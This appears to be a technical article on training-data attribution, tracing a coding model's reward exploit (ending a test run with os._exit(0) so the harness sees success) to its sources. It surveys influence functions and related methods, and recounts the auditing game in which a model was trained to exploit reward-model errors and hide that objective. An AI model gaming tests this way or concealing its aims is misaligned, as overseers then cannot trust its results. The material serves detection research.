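A large corpus contains text on almost anything, so finding documents about an exploit is not surprising in itself. Even test questions for language models appear in ordinary web crawls. In such crawls, Xu and colleagues found up to 40 percent of the entries they checked from SQuAD, a reading test.

Liu, Min and colleagues measured a base rate for exact matches. They took human-written text that was not in their 360-billion-token corpus and checked, at each point, how many of the preceding tokens appeared in the corpus in the same order. The median was six. The exit call is about that long, so a match for it is very weak evidence of a link. In a corpus of several trillion tokens, a match would have to be even longer to count as evidence. A match of fifty tokens would be much stronger evidence.

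For other kinds of search, the searcher has to find a suitable comparison. One option is to compare parts of the training data. If 40 out of 10,000 documents in a fine-tuning set describe ending a test run early, and only 2 out of 10,000 ordinary web pages do, the fine-tuning set has twenty times the rate and deserves a closer look. Another option is to compare the exploit with one the model does not use. Suppose the model always uses the exit call and never uses an object that counts as equal to anything. If the corpus describes both exploits equally often, the number of descriptions does not explain the model's choice.

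Comparing models also helps. If two models were trained on the same documents and only one cheats, the documents cannot fully explain the cheating, although they may still be necessary for it. Such comparisons can keep a searcher from giving too much weight to a matching document that the search would have found even if the model did not cheat.

### The auditing game

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether people could find a reward exploit that the researchers had planted. They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude on synthetic documents describing 52 fictional errors attributed to reward models. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, one was a preference for recipes with chocolate, whatever the dish. Another was a preference for Python variable names in camelCase, which goes against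 the usual convention.

The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to reward the model for exploiting 47 of these errors, and trained it to hide its objective. The documents gave the model a reason to hide it, because one of the 52 errors was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers in which a model admits to being affected by flaws in training.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model, and failed. The work took days, and Kocher and colleagues estimate it at tens of researcher-hours. Between them, the successful teams analysed the training data, tried to trick the model into revealing its objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity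 into components that people can often interpret.

One way to trick the model was to make it write the user's next message. Marks told VentureBeat that the model had learned to keep the secret as the assistant but not as the user, and sometimes revealed everything. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the original experiment got information about reward-model errors in only 1.2 percent of such samples, and in 11.4 percent when the model continued a text about the assistant in the third person. But a single leak is enough to suggest "reward model" as a search term, which a team with access to the training data can then look up.

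The result does not show how much the data search contributed, since the three successful teams also had the weights. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives a better idea. The company had AI agents play the same game many times, with tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and looking at its internal activity. A single agent won 13 percent of the time, and often lost because it stuck to an early hypothesis. When many agents worked in parallel and another program pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. Semantic search of the training data and the interpretability tools were the most important for winning. Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agents, so they may win less often on a new case.

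The search was easier than it would be for a real exploit. The teams knew there was something to find, and Marks and colleagues had written many documents on one odd subject. Ordinary text almost never discusses reward models' preference for chocolate, so someone who found one of the documents could easily find more. As far as anyone knows, no such collection led to the exit call. Its sources may be manuals and scripts that look like millions of others, or many documents may each have contributed too little to stand out.

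### Errors that training never rewarded

The model in the auditing game also exploited the five errors left out of its later training, and these are the most informative part of the experiment for tracing. A model that puts chocolate in its recipes may have learned to do so from the documents, the rewards, or both. The model received no rewards for exploiting the five omitted errors, so the documents are the most likely source of the idea that these behaviors score well. Its willingness to act on that idea probably came from the later training, which rewarded it for exploiting 47 other errors.

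Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and released both the model and the data. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A language model judge counted how many errors each answer exploited, and they treated the answers with the highest counts as the better ones. They trained on 46 errors and held out five, removing every example in which the judge detected an exploit of one of the five or an opportunity for one. The Llama model still exploited the held-out errors more often after this training than after training on the documents alone.

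When Sheshadri and colleagues later trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the held-out errors less often than before. They suspect that some answers that got through the filter didn't use a held-out error when they could have, and that the model learned to do the same. Training on pairs of answers avoids this problem if neither answer uses the held-out error, because the model learns only from the difference between them. So the same documents can lead to more or less exploitation depending on the later training, but a search of the documents would give the same result either way.

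Nobody has played the auditing game with the Llama model, but the researchers tried some of the auditing methods on it. After training in concealment, the model almost never revealed its objective, even when it wrote the user's message or continued a text in the third person. A sparse autoencoder made for the original Llama model was more useful. One of its components was active when the model recommended films for no reason, added needless decimal places or exploited other errors. It was also active on the training documents, including where they mention the Oxford study. This connects the behaviour to the documents through the model's internal activity as well as through shared words, but it is still only a correlation. The component also responds to chemistry and to machine learning in general, so searching a normal corpus with it would produce many false hits.

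Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether the model would exploit an error it had just read about. They put several news articles in the prompt, including one reporting that reward models favour a feature such as bullet points, and then asked about a different article. In the control condition, the preference was attributed to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. The Llama model was only slightly more likely to follow the preference when it was attributed to a reward model, and the difference could be due to chance. In the original Claude model, the corresponding gap had grown by 11 percentage points over training. The Llama model may therefore have learned to exploit the errors described in its training documents without developing much of a general tendency to please graders.

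## How influence functions estimate a document's effect

An influence function estimates how much an article in the training data affects a query, which is a number representing the behaviour, such as the log-probability of `os._exit(0)` as the answer to a coding task. Measuring the effect directly would mean giving the article slightly more weight, retraining the model and seeing how much the query changes. The influence function estimates that change from the model already trained. Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017.

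### From a small change in weight to a formula

Write θ for the list of all the model's weights and ℓ(θ, z) for the loss on a document z. For a language model, the loss is the sum of −log p over the document's tokens, so it is low when the model predicts the document well. Training on N documents means looking for the weights that minimise the average loss,

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, zᵢ).

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, derive the formula by adding one document z to this objective with a small extra weight ε:

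θ(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε ℓ(θ, z).

Setting ε to 1/N amounts to adding a second copy of the document, and −1/N amounts to removing it.

The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, lists how fast the quantity changes as each weight changes. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(θ(ε), z) = 0.

This holds for every small ε, which means that the left side does not change as ε changes. Taking its derivative at ε = 0 gives

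H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(θ, z) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, z).

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J. It describes curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Now let f(θ) be the query. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

influence(z) = df/dε = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, z).

The ᵀ turns the query's gradient into a row, so that the product is a single number.

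With this sign convention, a document with positive influence is a proponent, so giving it more weight should make the exit call more likely. Dividing the influence by N gives the estimated effect of one extra copy and also an estimate of Δ, which is how much the call's log-probability would fall if the document were missing. Signs differ between papers. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) has no minus sign in its formula because it predicts the effect of removing an example.

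### Two weights and two documents

Suppose a model has only two weights, with curvature 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so H = diag(10, 0.1). Let −∇f = (1, 0.5), so the exit call becomes more likely when either weight decreases. Document A has gradient (1, 0) and document B has gradient (0, 0.2). Counting A more heavily in training lowers the first weight, and counting B more heavily lowers the second.

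| Score | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient product | 1 | 0.1 |
| Influence | 1 × 1 / 10 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 1 |
| Influence with damping 0.1 | 1 / 10.1 ≈ 0.10 | 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 |
| Influence with damping 1 | 1 / 11 ≈ 0.09 | 0.1 / 1.1 ≈ 0.09 |

The gradient product is ten times larger for A than for B, but the influence formula scores B ten times higher than A. A has the larger gradient, but even a small change in the weight it affects raises the average loss steeply, so the new minimum is close to the old one. B has a smaller gradient, but it affects a weight that has little effect on the loss for the rest of the corpus, so that weight moves twenty times as far before the other documents' gradients balance B's.

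In a real model, a steep direction might correspond to something almost every Python file depends on, such as how to close a bracket. A flat direction might correspond to something few documents affect, such as what happens when a process ends in the middle of a test run. An article about the exit call could then matter a lot even though its gradient is small. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes its curvature correction in similar terms, as favouring influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the model broadly.

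Damping adds a small number λ to every curvature before inverting. It mostly affects nearly flat directions, preventing them from producing enormous scores. Damping of 0.1 leaves A's score almost unchanged and halves B's. At λ = 1 the two documents tie, and above that A leads again, because with very heavy damping the formula becomes a rescaled gradient product. The choice of λ can therefore change which document ranks first.

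### What the derivation assumes

The formula is exact only for an infinitely small change in the document's weight, and only if training has reached a minimum of a convex loss. A convex loss never curves downwards. If it curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl, it has one lowest point and H has an inverse.

Developers stop training language models before the loss reaches a minimum, partly to save compute and partly to avoid overfitting. The weights would therefore keep changing if training continued, even on the same data. If researchers remove a document and train further, the change in the weights reflects both the missing document and the extra training.

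Their loss is not convex either. Many different sets of weights fit the data about equally well, and the random starting point and the order of the documents affect which one training reaches. The loss is completely flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. If the second curvature in the example were zero, B's influence would be undefined. If it were −0.1, B's influence would be −1, and B would appear to discourage the exploit even though it is a proponent.

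A small change in weight is a more reasonable assumption, since one document among billions is a small part of the corpus, but it is less reasonable for groups of documents. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the error of the straight-line estimate rises sharply as more examples are removed. Adding up the influences of every manual that explains exit codes may therefore poorly predict what would happen if all of them were removed.

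Influence functions are also harder to apply to models trained in several stages, because J describes only one stage and the weights after reinforcement learning do not minimise the pretraining loss. Grosse and colleagues computed influences only for pretrained models. They read the results as evidence about which responses the model could produce before fine-tuning, not about why the finished assistant prefers one response to another.

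### A response near the final weights

Since the assumptions fail for neural networks, it is unclear what the formula estimates when applied to one. Bae and colleagues compared its predictions with the results of retraining without single examples, and split the disagreement into five parts. First, retraining normally starts from scratch, while the formula describes a change that starts from the trained weights. Second, damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones. Third, the trained weights are not at a minimum. The last two parts are the errors from the linear approximation and from computing H⁻¹ times a vector.

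The first three parts accounted for most of the disagreement in neural networks, and Bae and colleagues argue that they are not really errors. They reflect a different counterfactual, which the researchers wrote down as the proximal Bregman objective. With θˢ for the final weights and h(θ, xᵢ) for the model's predictions on training example i, the new weights minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(h(θ, xᵢ), h(θˢ, xᵢ)) + ε ℓ(θ, z) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

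D is a Bregman divergence, a measure of how far the new predictions are from the old ones. For a language model, this term has the same effect as training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the actual next tokens. The middle term gives the document its extra weight, and the last term penalises changes to the model's parameters. When ε is zero, θˢ is the best solution even if the original training had not converged. The proximal Bregman response function describes how the solution changes with ε.

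Its derivative at ε = 0 is −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θˢ, z), where I is the identity matrix. This is the earlier formula with damping added and H replaced by G, the Gauss–Newton Hessian. G keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's predictions but treats the predictions as a linear function of the weights. It never has negative curvature, so G + λI always has an inverse.

To test this reading, Bae and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and deleted one training example at a time, 20 times in all. For a small network, the influence estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with the results of retraining from scratch, 0.22 with retraining from the final weights, and 0.98 with the proximal Bregman response. For ResNet-20, a deeper network, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. Although the sample was small, the estimates matched the proximal Bregman response much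 more closely than either kind of retraining in both networks.

For the exit call, influence functions estimate how a finished model would change if someone nudged it towards the article while holding its other predictions roughly in place. Bae and colleagues consider this good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples. But a developer who wants to drop documents before training the next model needs to know how a model trained from scratch without them would behave, which may be different. Suppose the article gave the model its first working idea of the exploit early in training, and thousands of later scripts then strengthened it. A nudge at the end could have almost no effect, even if the model would never have learned the exploit without the article. Grosse and colleagues also expect influence functions to miss changes such as the formation of complex circuits inside the network.

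### Making the calculation fit: EK-FAC

The largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied has 52 billion weights, so its Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, which is too large to store, let alone invert. An older algorithm, LiSSA, approximates the inverse times the query's gradient in small repeated steps, without ever writing out the matrix. It often needs thousands of steps, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and it has to start again for every query. Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC) instead fits a simplified version of G once per model that is easy to invert for any query.

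The program can compute G from gradients alone. At each point in a sample of training text, it draws a token from the model's prediction for the next token and computes the gradient of that token's log-probability. It then averages the products of every pair of entries in each gradient to get G. Grosse and colleagues did this only for the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token's vector separately. They treated the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, as fixed. The perceptron layers contain most of the weights, but the method misses any influence that works through attention.

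The first simplification treats the weights of different layers as unrelated. G then has one block for each layer and zeros everywhere else, so the program can invert each block separately. A document's influence also becomes a sum over layers, which shows where in the network the document acts.

A single block is still too large. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, and its block has 16 trillion entries. But for one token, the gradient of each weight is just the activation at its input times the gradient at its output. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, assumes that these two quantities are independent. The block then becomes

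G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S,

where A contains the average products of pairs of input activations and S the average products of pairs of output gradients. The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of A by every entry of S. The two matrices have only 17 million entries between them, and the inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so it is enough to invert the small ones.

Some inputs produce both strong activations and large gradients, so the two are not really independent, and K-FAC gets the curvature wrong for these inputs. EK-FAC corrects part of this error. The eigenvectors of A ⊗ S are directions in which curvature acts separately, and the eigenvalues are the amounts of curvature along them. K-FAC computes each eigenvalue by multiplying one from A by one from S. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each one as the average squared gradient in that direction. This also helps account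 for the dependence between neighbouring tokens. Grosse and colleagues fitted A and S as if tokens were independent, then measured the eigenvalues using gradients summed over whole sequences.

To apply the result to a query, the program expresses the query's gradient in these directions, divides each component by its eigenvalue plus λ, and converts back. This gives a vector v that is the same for every document. In the two-weight example without damping, v is (0.1, 5), and its dot products with the documents' gradients are 0.1 for A and 1 for B. Scoring each document then takes only its gradient and one dot product with v, although computing gradients for a whole corpus still takes a great deal of computation.

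Grosse and colleagues set λ in each layer to a tenth of the average eigenvalue. In the example, λ would be about 0.5, and B would lead by only 0.17 to 0.10. So the usual amount of damping can remove much of what the curvature correction adds.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" tests EK-FAC on small networks and on a language model with 810 million weights. EK-FAC approximated the proximal Bregman response more accurately than plain gradient products did, and about as accurately as LiSSA, which took much longer. These tests don't measure how well the proximal Bregman response predicts the results of retraining a language model.

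### Cheaper relatives

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, leave out the Hessian altogether. Their method, TracIn, follows the query's loss during training. One step of gradient descent on document z, with learning rate η, changes the weights by −η ∇ℓ(θ, z). To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on the query q by η times the product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these amounts over saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

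TracIn(z, q) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(θₜ, z) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, q).

TracIn uses checkpoints from throughout training, so it can detect the effect of a document that mattered early on, which a calculation at the final weights may miss. But it does not account for how later training on other documents changed that effect. With one checkpoint, it ranks A above B, as the plain gradient product does. The ideal version also assumes that the model trains on one example at a time by simple gradient descent, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. Language models train on large batches, usually with optimisers that rescale each weight's step.

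*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that TracIn also gives overly high scores to unusual examples with very large gradients. Gradient cosine similarity avoids this by normalising for the gradients' length, as semantic search does for its vectors. In the example, it gives A 0.89 and B 0.45. B's short gradient no longer lowers its score, but A still ranks first because cosine similarity ignores curvature.

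Researchers can also combine normalisation with a curvature correction. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) does this with EK-FAC to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating. A side effect is that very short texts can rank highly. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) traced facts in models trained on Wikipedia and found that, on average, 22 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences per query had no finite verb. Most of these were fragments such as a city's name and a date, because a single mention makes up most of the gradient in a very short text. For the same reason, a two-line script ending in an exit call could outrank a long article about the exploit.

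TRAK keeps a curvature correction but makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert. It treats the network as a linear model whose inputs are the network's own gradients, and projects each gradient onto a few thousand random directions. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), the linear approximation introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from unimportant ones. The projection can harm the results more, and with too few directions TRAK may not reliably find the influential examples. This analysis covers models with fewer weights than training examples.

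TRAK also works better when it averages scores over several independently trained models. *TRAK* (2023) tried up to 100 models on a small image dataset. Training that many large language models is infeasible, so anyone using TRAK to trace an exploit would probably lose most of this benefit.

Sindlinger and colleagues compared three levels of curvature correction on GPT-2-type models. Gradient similarity, which has no correction, was consistently the worst at finding training sentences with the property they were tracing. K-FAC did best on four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar did best on facts. TrackStar, the influence method from Chang and colleagues' fact-tracing study, estimates curvature from compressed gradients of both the documents and the queries. Correcting for curvature seems worthwhile, but the best approximation depended on the property being traced.

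### Better curvature estimates

A more accurate Hessian may not give more accurate attributions, because the formula's assumptions don't hold anyway. Hong and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to compute the full Hessian. They used 1,797 tiny images of handwritten digits and retrained about 5,000 times per setting, each time on a random half of the training data. They predicted each retrained model's behaviour by adding up the influence scores of the examples in its half, then compared the predicted ranking of the models with the actual one.

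More accurate approximations of the curvature gave better predictions. The full Hessian and G did best, followed by G with separate layer blocks, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounted for 41 to 60 percent of the total error in the curvature, depending on how long the network had trained, so EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction is well worth the extra computation in this setting. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from the correction in their language models and used plain K-FAC.

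EK-FAC cannot correct the directions, which Hong and colleagues found become less accurate as networks get deeper. After 10 passes through the data, replacing H with G accounted for only 3.5 percent of the curvature error but about 72 percent of the loss in prediction quality. After 1,000 passes, it accounted for 5 percent of that loss. The replacement could therefore make influence estimates less accurate for language models, whose training also stops before convergence, but results from networks 16 units wide may not apply to them.

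*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASTRA, an algorithm that improves on EK-FAC. ASTRA takes small repeated steps, as LiSSA does, but rescales them with the EK-FAC matrix, and it usually needed fewer than 200 steps. In a test on an image classifier, with averaging over several trained models, the correlation with retraining results was 0.25 for EK-FAC and 0.6 for ASTRA. The gain was unusually large because EK-FAC makes extra simplifications for that type of network.

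The two-weight example shows why the rescaling helps. With a step size of 0.09 and no rescaling, A's score is within one percent of its final value after two steps, but B's score is still only about 0.6 after a hundred steps, when its final value is 1. Stopping early therefore acts like extra damping, mostly in the flat directions. Wang and colleagues found that these directions contribute a lot to the accuracy of influence estimates. A method that discards the flat directions to save memory could miss the documents that resemble B.

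### Differentiating through training

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the Hessian by differentiating through the training run itself. Each training update depends on the weight of every document in its batch. *MAGIC* starts with the query's gradient at the final model parameters and works backwards through the updates, using the chain rule to compute how much a small change in each document's weight at each update would have altered the query. Adding up a document's contributions gives its exact influence on that run. Saving every intermediate state would take too much memory, so the program saves a few and recomputes the others.

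MAGIC requires neither convergence nor a convex loss. It still uses a straight line to predict the effect of removing documents, but it computes the slope exactly. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random one-percent subsets of the training data and retrained with the same starting point and data order. For an image classifier, MAGIC's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20 percent, because the true response is curved.

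MAGIC also comes closer to what a developer wants to know, because it estimates the effect of changing the training data throughout the run, not just the effect of a small change at the end. However, the estimate applies to one particular run, and predicting the average effect over random starts would require repeating the calculation for several runs.

Training also has to be smooth: a small change in a document's weight must not change the result erratically. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the underlying technique, treats modifying them as a separate challenge. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps before starting the calculation is often enough, but the data used in those steps then gets no score.

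One calculation scores every training document. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that the same calculation also predicts the effect of removing any subset of them. But each query needs its own calculation, which takes three to five times as much compute as the training run. That is feasible for a developer studying one exploit and a modest fine-tuning set. For a full pretraining corpus, a single query would take several times as much compute as pretraining the model, so approximations such as EK-FAC are the practical choice.

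## From an exploit to a ranked list of documents: choosing the query and covering the corpus

To trace the exit-code exploit with an influence function, the investigator has to choose a number that represents the exploit and the documents to score. The formula ranks documents by their effect on that number, so a poor choice can put thousands of harmless Python scripts above the article that explains the exploit. The choice of documents matters because computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining did.

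### The procedure for the exit call

Suppose a coding model has finished reinforcement learning and now often writes `os._exit(0)`. The investigator collects transcripts of this, checks with a strict grader that they really are exploits, and cuts each one just before the exit call. Everything before the cut is the prompt, and the call is the completion. Grosse and colleagues define the query for such a pair as

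f(θ) = log p(completion | prompt; θ).

A program then estimates each candidate document's influence on f, using EK-FAC to approximate the curvature, and sorts the documents by score. The investigator reads the top of the list or averages the scores over groups of similar documents.

The query depends on where the transcript is cut into prompt and completion. A token with a predicted probability near 1 adds very little to the gradient, because its probability can hardly rise. If the cut comes after the model has written `import os` and a comment about finishing early, the exit call may be close to certain, and the query would miss the point where the model started to cheat. An earlier cut includes that point but also puts more ordinary code into the completion.

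The choice of model also matters. Pretraining documents shaped the base model, but the exploit may be rare until reinforcement learning is over. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) took the document gradients from the base version of Olmo 3 and the query gradients from its instruction-tuned version, a split borrowed from *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). This method requires the crude assumption that the curvature of the later training is the identity matrix. It presumably works best if that training changed the weights only a little, so a long run of reinforcement learning could make it less reliable.

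### Documents that merely share syntax

Many documents can raise the log-probability of the exit call, the obvious query, without having anything to do with cheating. For example, a script that ends a child process with `os._exit(0)` makes `_exit` more likely after `os.` in any task. Such a script may be a genuine proponent without helping a developer understand why the model cheats.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, measured how much gradients depend on an example's form. They took questions from five benchmarks, including trivia, school mathematics and code, and wrote each set in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a letter from A to D, or a JSON record. This produced 35 datasets, and any two shared a task, a format or neither. They then compared the gradients of 64 examples from each dataset.

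Datasets with the same answer format but different tasks had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, after a correction for noise. The same questions in different kinds of format had a similarity of about zero, no higher than between unrelated datasets. This held in eight models from four families, and in Olmo from early pretraining onwards. Shared answer words cannot directly explain the pattern, because the researchers left out the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back.

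Kim and colleagues also examined the fine-tuning examples that LESS, a data-selection method based on gradient similarity, selected for three benchmarks. For a benchmark with lettered answers, examples with lettered answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. By analogy, a one-line Python query will probably favour training examples that end in one line of Python.

These experiments used short answers and gradients without a full curvature correction, so the effect may be weaker for EK-FAC scores of whole documents. A preference for matching format is not always a mistake, because training on examples in the right format often does improve benchmark scores, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. It is a problem here because the investigator wanted documents that match in something other than format.

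### Reasoning about the grader, and choosing between answers

If the model writes out its reasoning, the investigator can trace a sentence such as "the harness only looks at the exit code" instead of the call. The completion then contains words about graders, so explanations of test harnesses and articles about reward hacking have a better chance of ranking highly. But the query now measures how documents affect the probability of that sentence, and a document could make the model more likely to write about the harness without making it more likely to cheat. The auditing experiments also showed that a model's stated reasons can be misleading. Format matters here too, since other step-by-step reasoning may rank highly just because it has the same form.

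Another option is to compare an exploiting answer with an honest answer to the same task:

f(θ) = log p(exploit | task; θ) − log p(honest answer | task; θ).

A document that makes all Python code more likely raises both terms, so its effect largely cancels. The influence formula is linear in the query's gradient, so the new score is the difference between the document's two scores. However, only one of the answers contains an exit call, so scripts that end child processes could still rank highly.

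To remove those scripts, the investigator could keep the answer the same and change the grader. In one prompt, the harness would read pytest's exit code, and in the other, a separate process would check the returned value. The query would be the log-probability of the exit call under the first prompt minus that under the second. Suppose an ordinary script raises the log-probability by 0.020 under both prompts, while an article about the exploit raises it by 0.015 under the first and 0.003 under the second. The plain query ranks the script first, but the difference gives the script a score of zero and the article 0.012. This design only makes sense if the model cheats more when the prompt describes a grader that the cheat would fool, and it would miss documents that encourage early exits regardless of the grader.

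An exploit may also take too many forms for any fixed answer to represent it. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, describe a way to build a query from a whole set of attempts. The model answers a prompt many times, and a judge scores each answer for how strongly it shows the behaviour. The query then comes from GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each score with the average for the group:

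f(θ) = Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) log p(yᵢ | prompt; θ),

where yᵢ is an attempt, rᵢ is its score and r̄ is the average score. The scores themselves do not need to be differentiable, because the gradient passes only through the log-probabilities. For the exit call, rᵢ could be 1 for a confirmed exploit and 0 otherwise. The resulting gradient would point from honest attempts towards exploiting ones, averaged over all the ways in which the model wrote them. If every attempt is an exploit, or none is, all the differences are zero and there is nothing to trace.

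### Tracing an internal direction

Instead of an output, the query can be a pattern in the model's internal activity. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of a layer's activations, so that the activations move further along the direction when the concept is present. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use such a direction, v, to define the query

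f(θ) = v · a(x; θ),

where a(x; θ) is the layer's activation vector when the model processes a test text x. The rest of the influence calculation stays the same. A proponent is now a document that should make the concept more active on that text.

A model fine-tuned on extreme opinions illustrates the benefit of using a direction as the query. Asked about revenge, the model gave violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. A sparse autoencoder grouped the influential training examples by topic. For ordinary influence functions, the top groups included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. With a direction for "evil" as the query, they included historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality. This is a single answer, but it shows how incidental wording can dominate a query's results.

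Concept Influence takes about as long as ordinary influence functions, the main baseline. On 1,000 training examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and ordinary influence functions took 1,161, excluding the time to estimate the curvature. Kowal and colleagues also derive two shortcuts by replacing the curvature matrix with the identity and ignoring how a change in the weights affects different texts differently. Projection difference, which took 142 seconds, measures how much further along v the activations lie for the training answer than for the model's own answer to the same prompt. The vector filter, which took 57 seconds, leaves out the model's own answer and scores each example by v · a alone. At these speeds, a million examples would take about 16 hours with the vector filter and two weeks with Concept Influence.

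The vector filter is a form of semantic search that uses the model's own representations, and it can still be useful. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations of which 2 to 3 percent are toxic, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 percent of examples that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. This is modest evidence because all the evil scores are low. In tests on fine-tuning data designed to cause misalignment, the filter sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples were wrong answers to mathematics problems. Concept Influence was more dependable on those examples.

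The main and supplementary experiments traced evil, sycophancy and a planted trigger in a very small model, but not a concept of graders. The method could be adapted, for instance by setting v to the average difference between activations on exploiting and honest solutions. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives some reason to think a suitable direction exists. It extracted directions for three concepts, including "shortcut", from a coding model before and after reinforcement learning on tasks the model could cheat on. Each direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with its earlier version, so an investigator could apply the same direction to both models. The component that Sheshadri and colleagues found for reward-model errors is another candidate.

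Such a query would also give no credit to documents that act through later layers, because the activations at one layer depend only on the weights up to that layer. If some documents teach the model to recognise a weak grader and others teach it to act on this, a query using a direction in a middle layer might find mostly the documents that teach recognition.

### Probes on preference data

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced a behaviour that nobody had planted. Olmo 2 7B goes through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation on 378,341 pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Before the second stage, the model almost always refused harmful requests that came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit, but afterwards it sometimes complied with them.

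The researchers found 150 prompts that produced this change. For each one, they ran the old refusal and the new harmful answer through the earlier model, averaged the layer 20 activations over each answer, and subtracted one average from the other. The mean of the 150 differences was their probe. They computed the same kind of difference for each preference pair, subtracting the rejected answer's average from the accepted answer's, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity with the probe. Adding the probe to the earlier model's activations made it comply with requests that had a formatting instruction, but had little effect on those without one, so the probe seems to capture this behaviour and not just harmfulness in general.

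In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. To create these pairs, several models answered each prompt and GPT-4o graded the answers. This process resembles a reward exploit because the answer with the highest grade became the accepted one, even when refusing would have been better.

The baselines were a version of LESS adapted to preference pairs, a language model that judged each answer's toxicity, and random removal. The researchers removed the top-ranked pairs and repeated the preference training. With the full dataset, 7.63 percent of responses to the test prompts were harmful. The table gives the percentage after each removal.

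| Ranking method | Cost of ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 |
| LESS | $320 | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 |
| Language-model judge | $500 | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 |
| Probe | $30 | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 |

The probe did best when the researchers removed the most pairs, while LESS and the judge did better than the probe when they removed only 3,000. Random removal alone varied by 1.5 percentage points, so the probe's lead of 0.75 points over the judge could easily be chance. All three rankings clearly beat random removal in most conditions.

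Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the probe's top 30,000 pairs, instead of removing those pairs, reduced harmful answers to 1.66 percent, but accuracy in school mathematics fell from 72.5 to about 68 percent. Swapping the answers in 30,000 random pairs also reduced harmful answers, to 4.96 percent, so not all of the improvement came from choosing the right pairs.

The rankings can also help identify a source of the behaviour. Twenty models had written the answers, and the researchers removed all pairs involving the four models that contributed most to the top of each ranking. A variant of the probe that compares each pair with the 150 differences separately gave the best result, 1.17 percent. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the web version of the paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that each ranking method led to a different set of four models. Removing any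 of these sets reduced the behaviour considerably, so a large reduction does not show that a ranking has found the only source, or even the main one.

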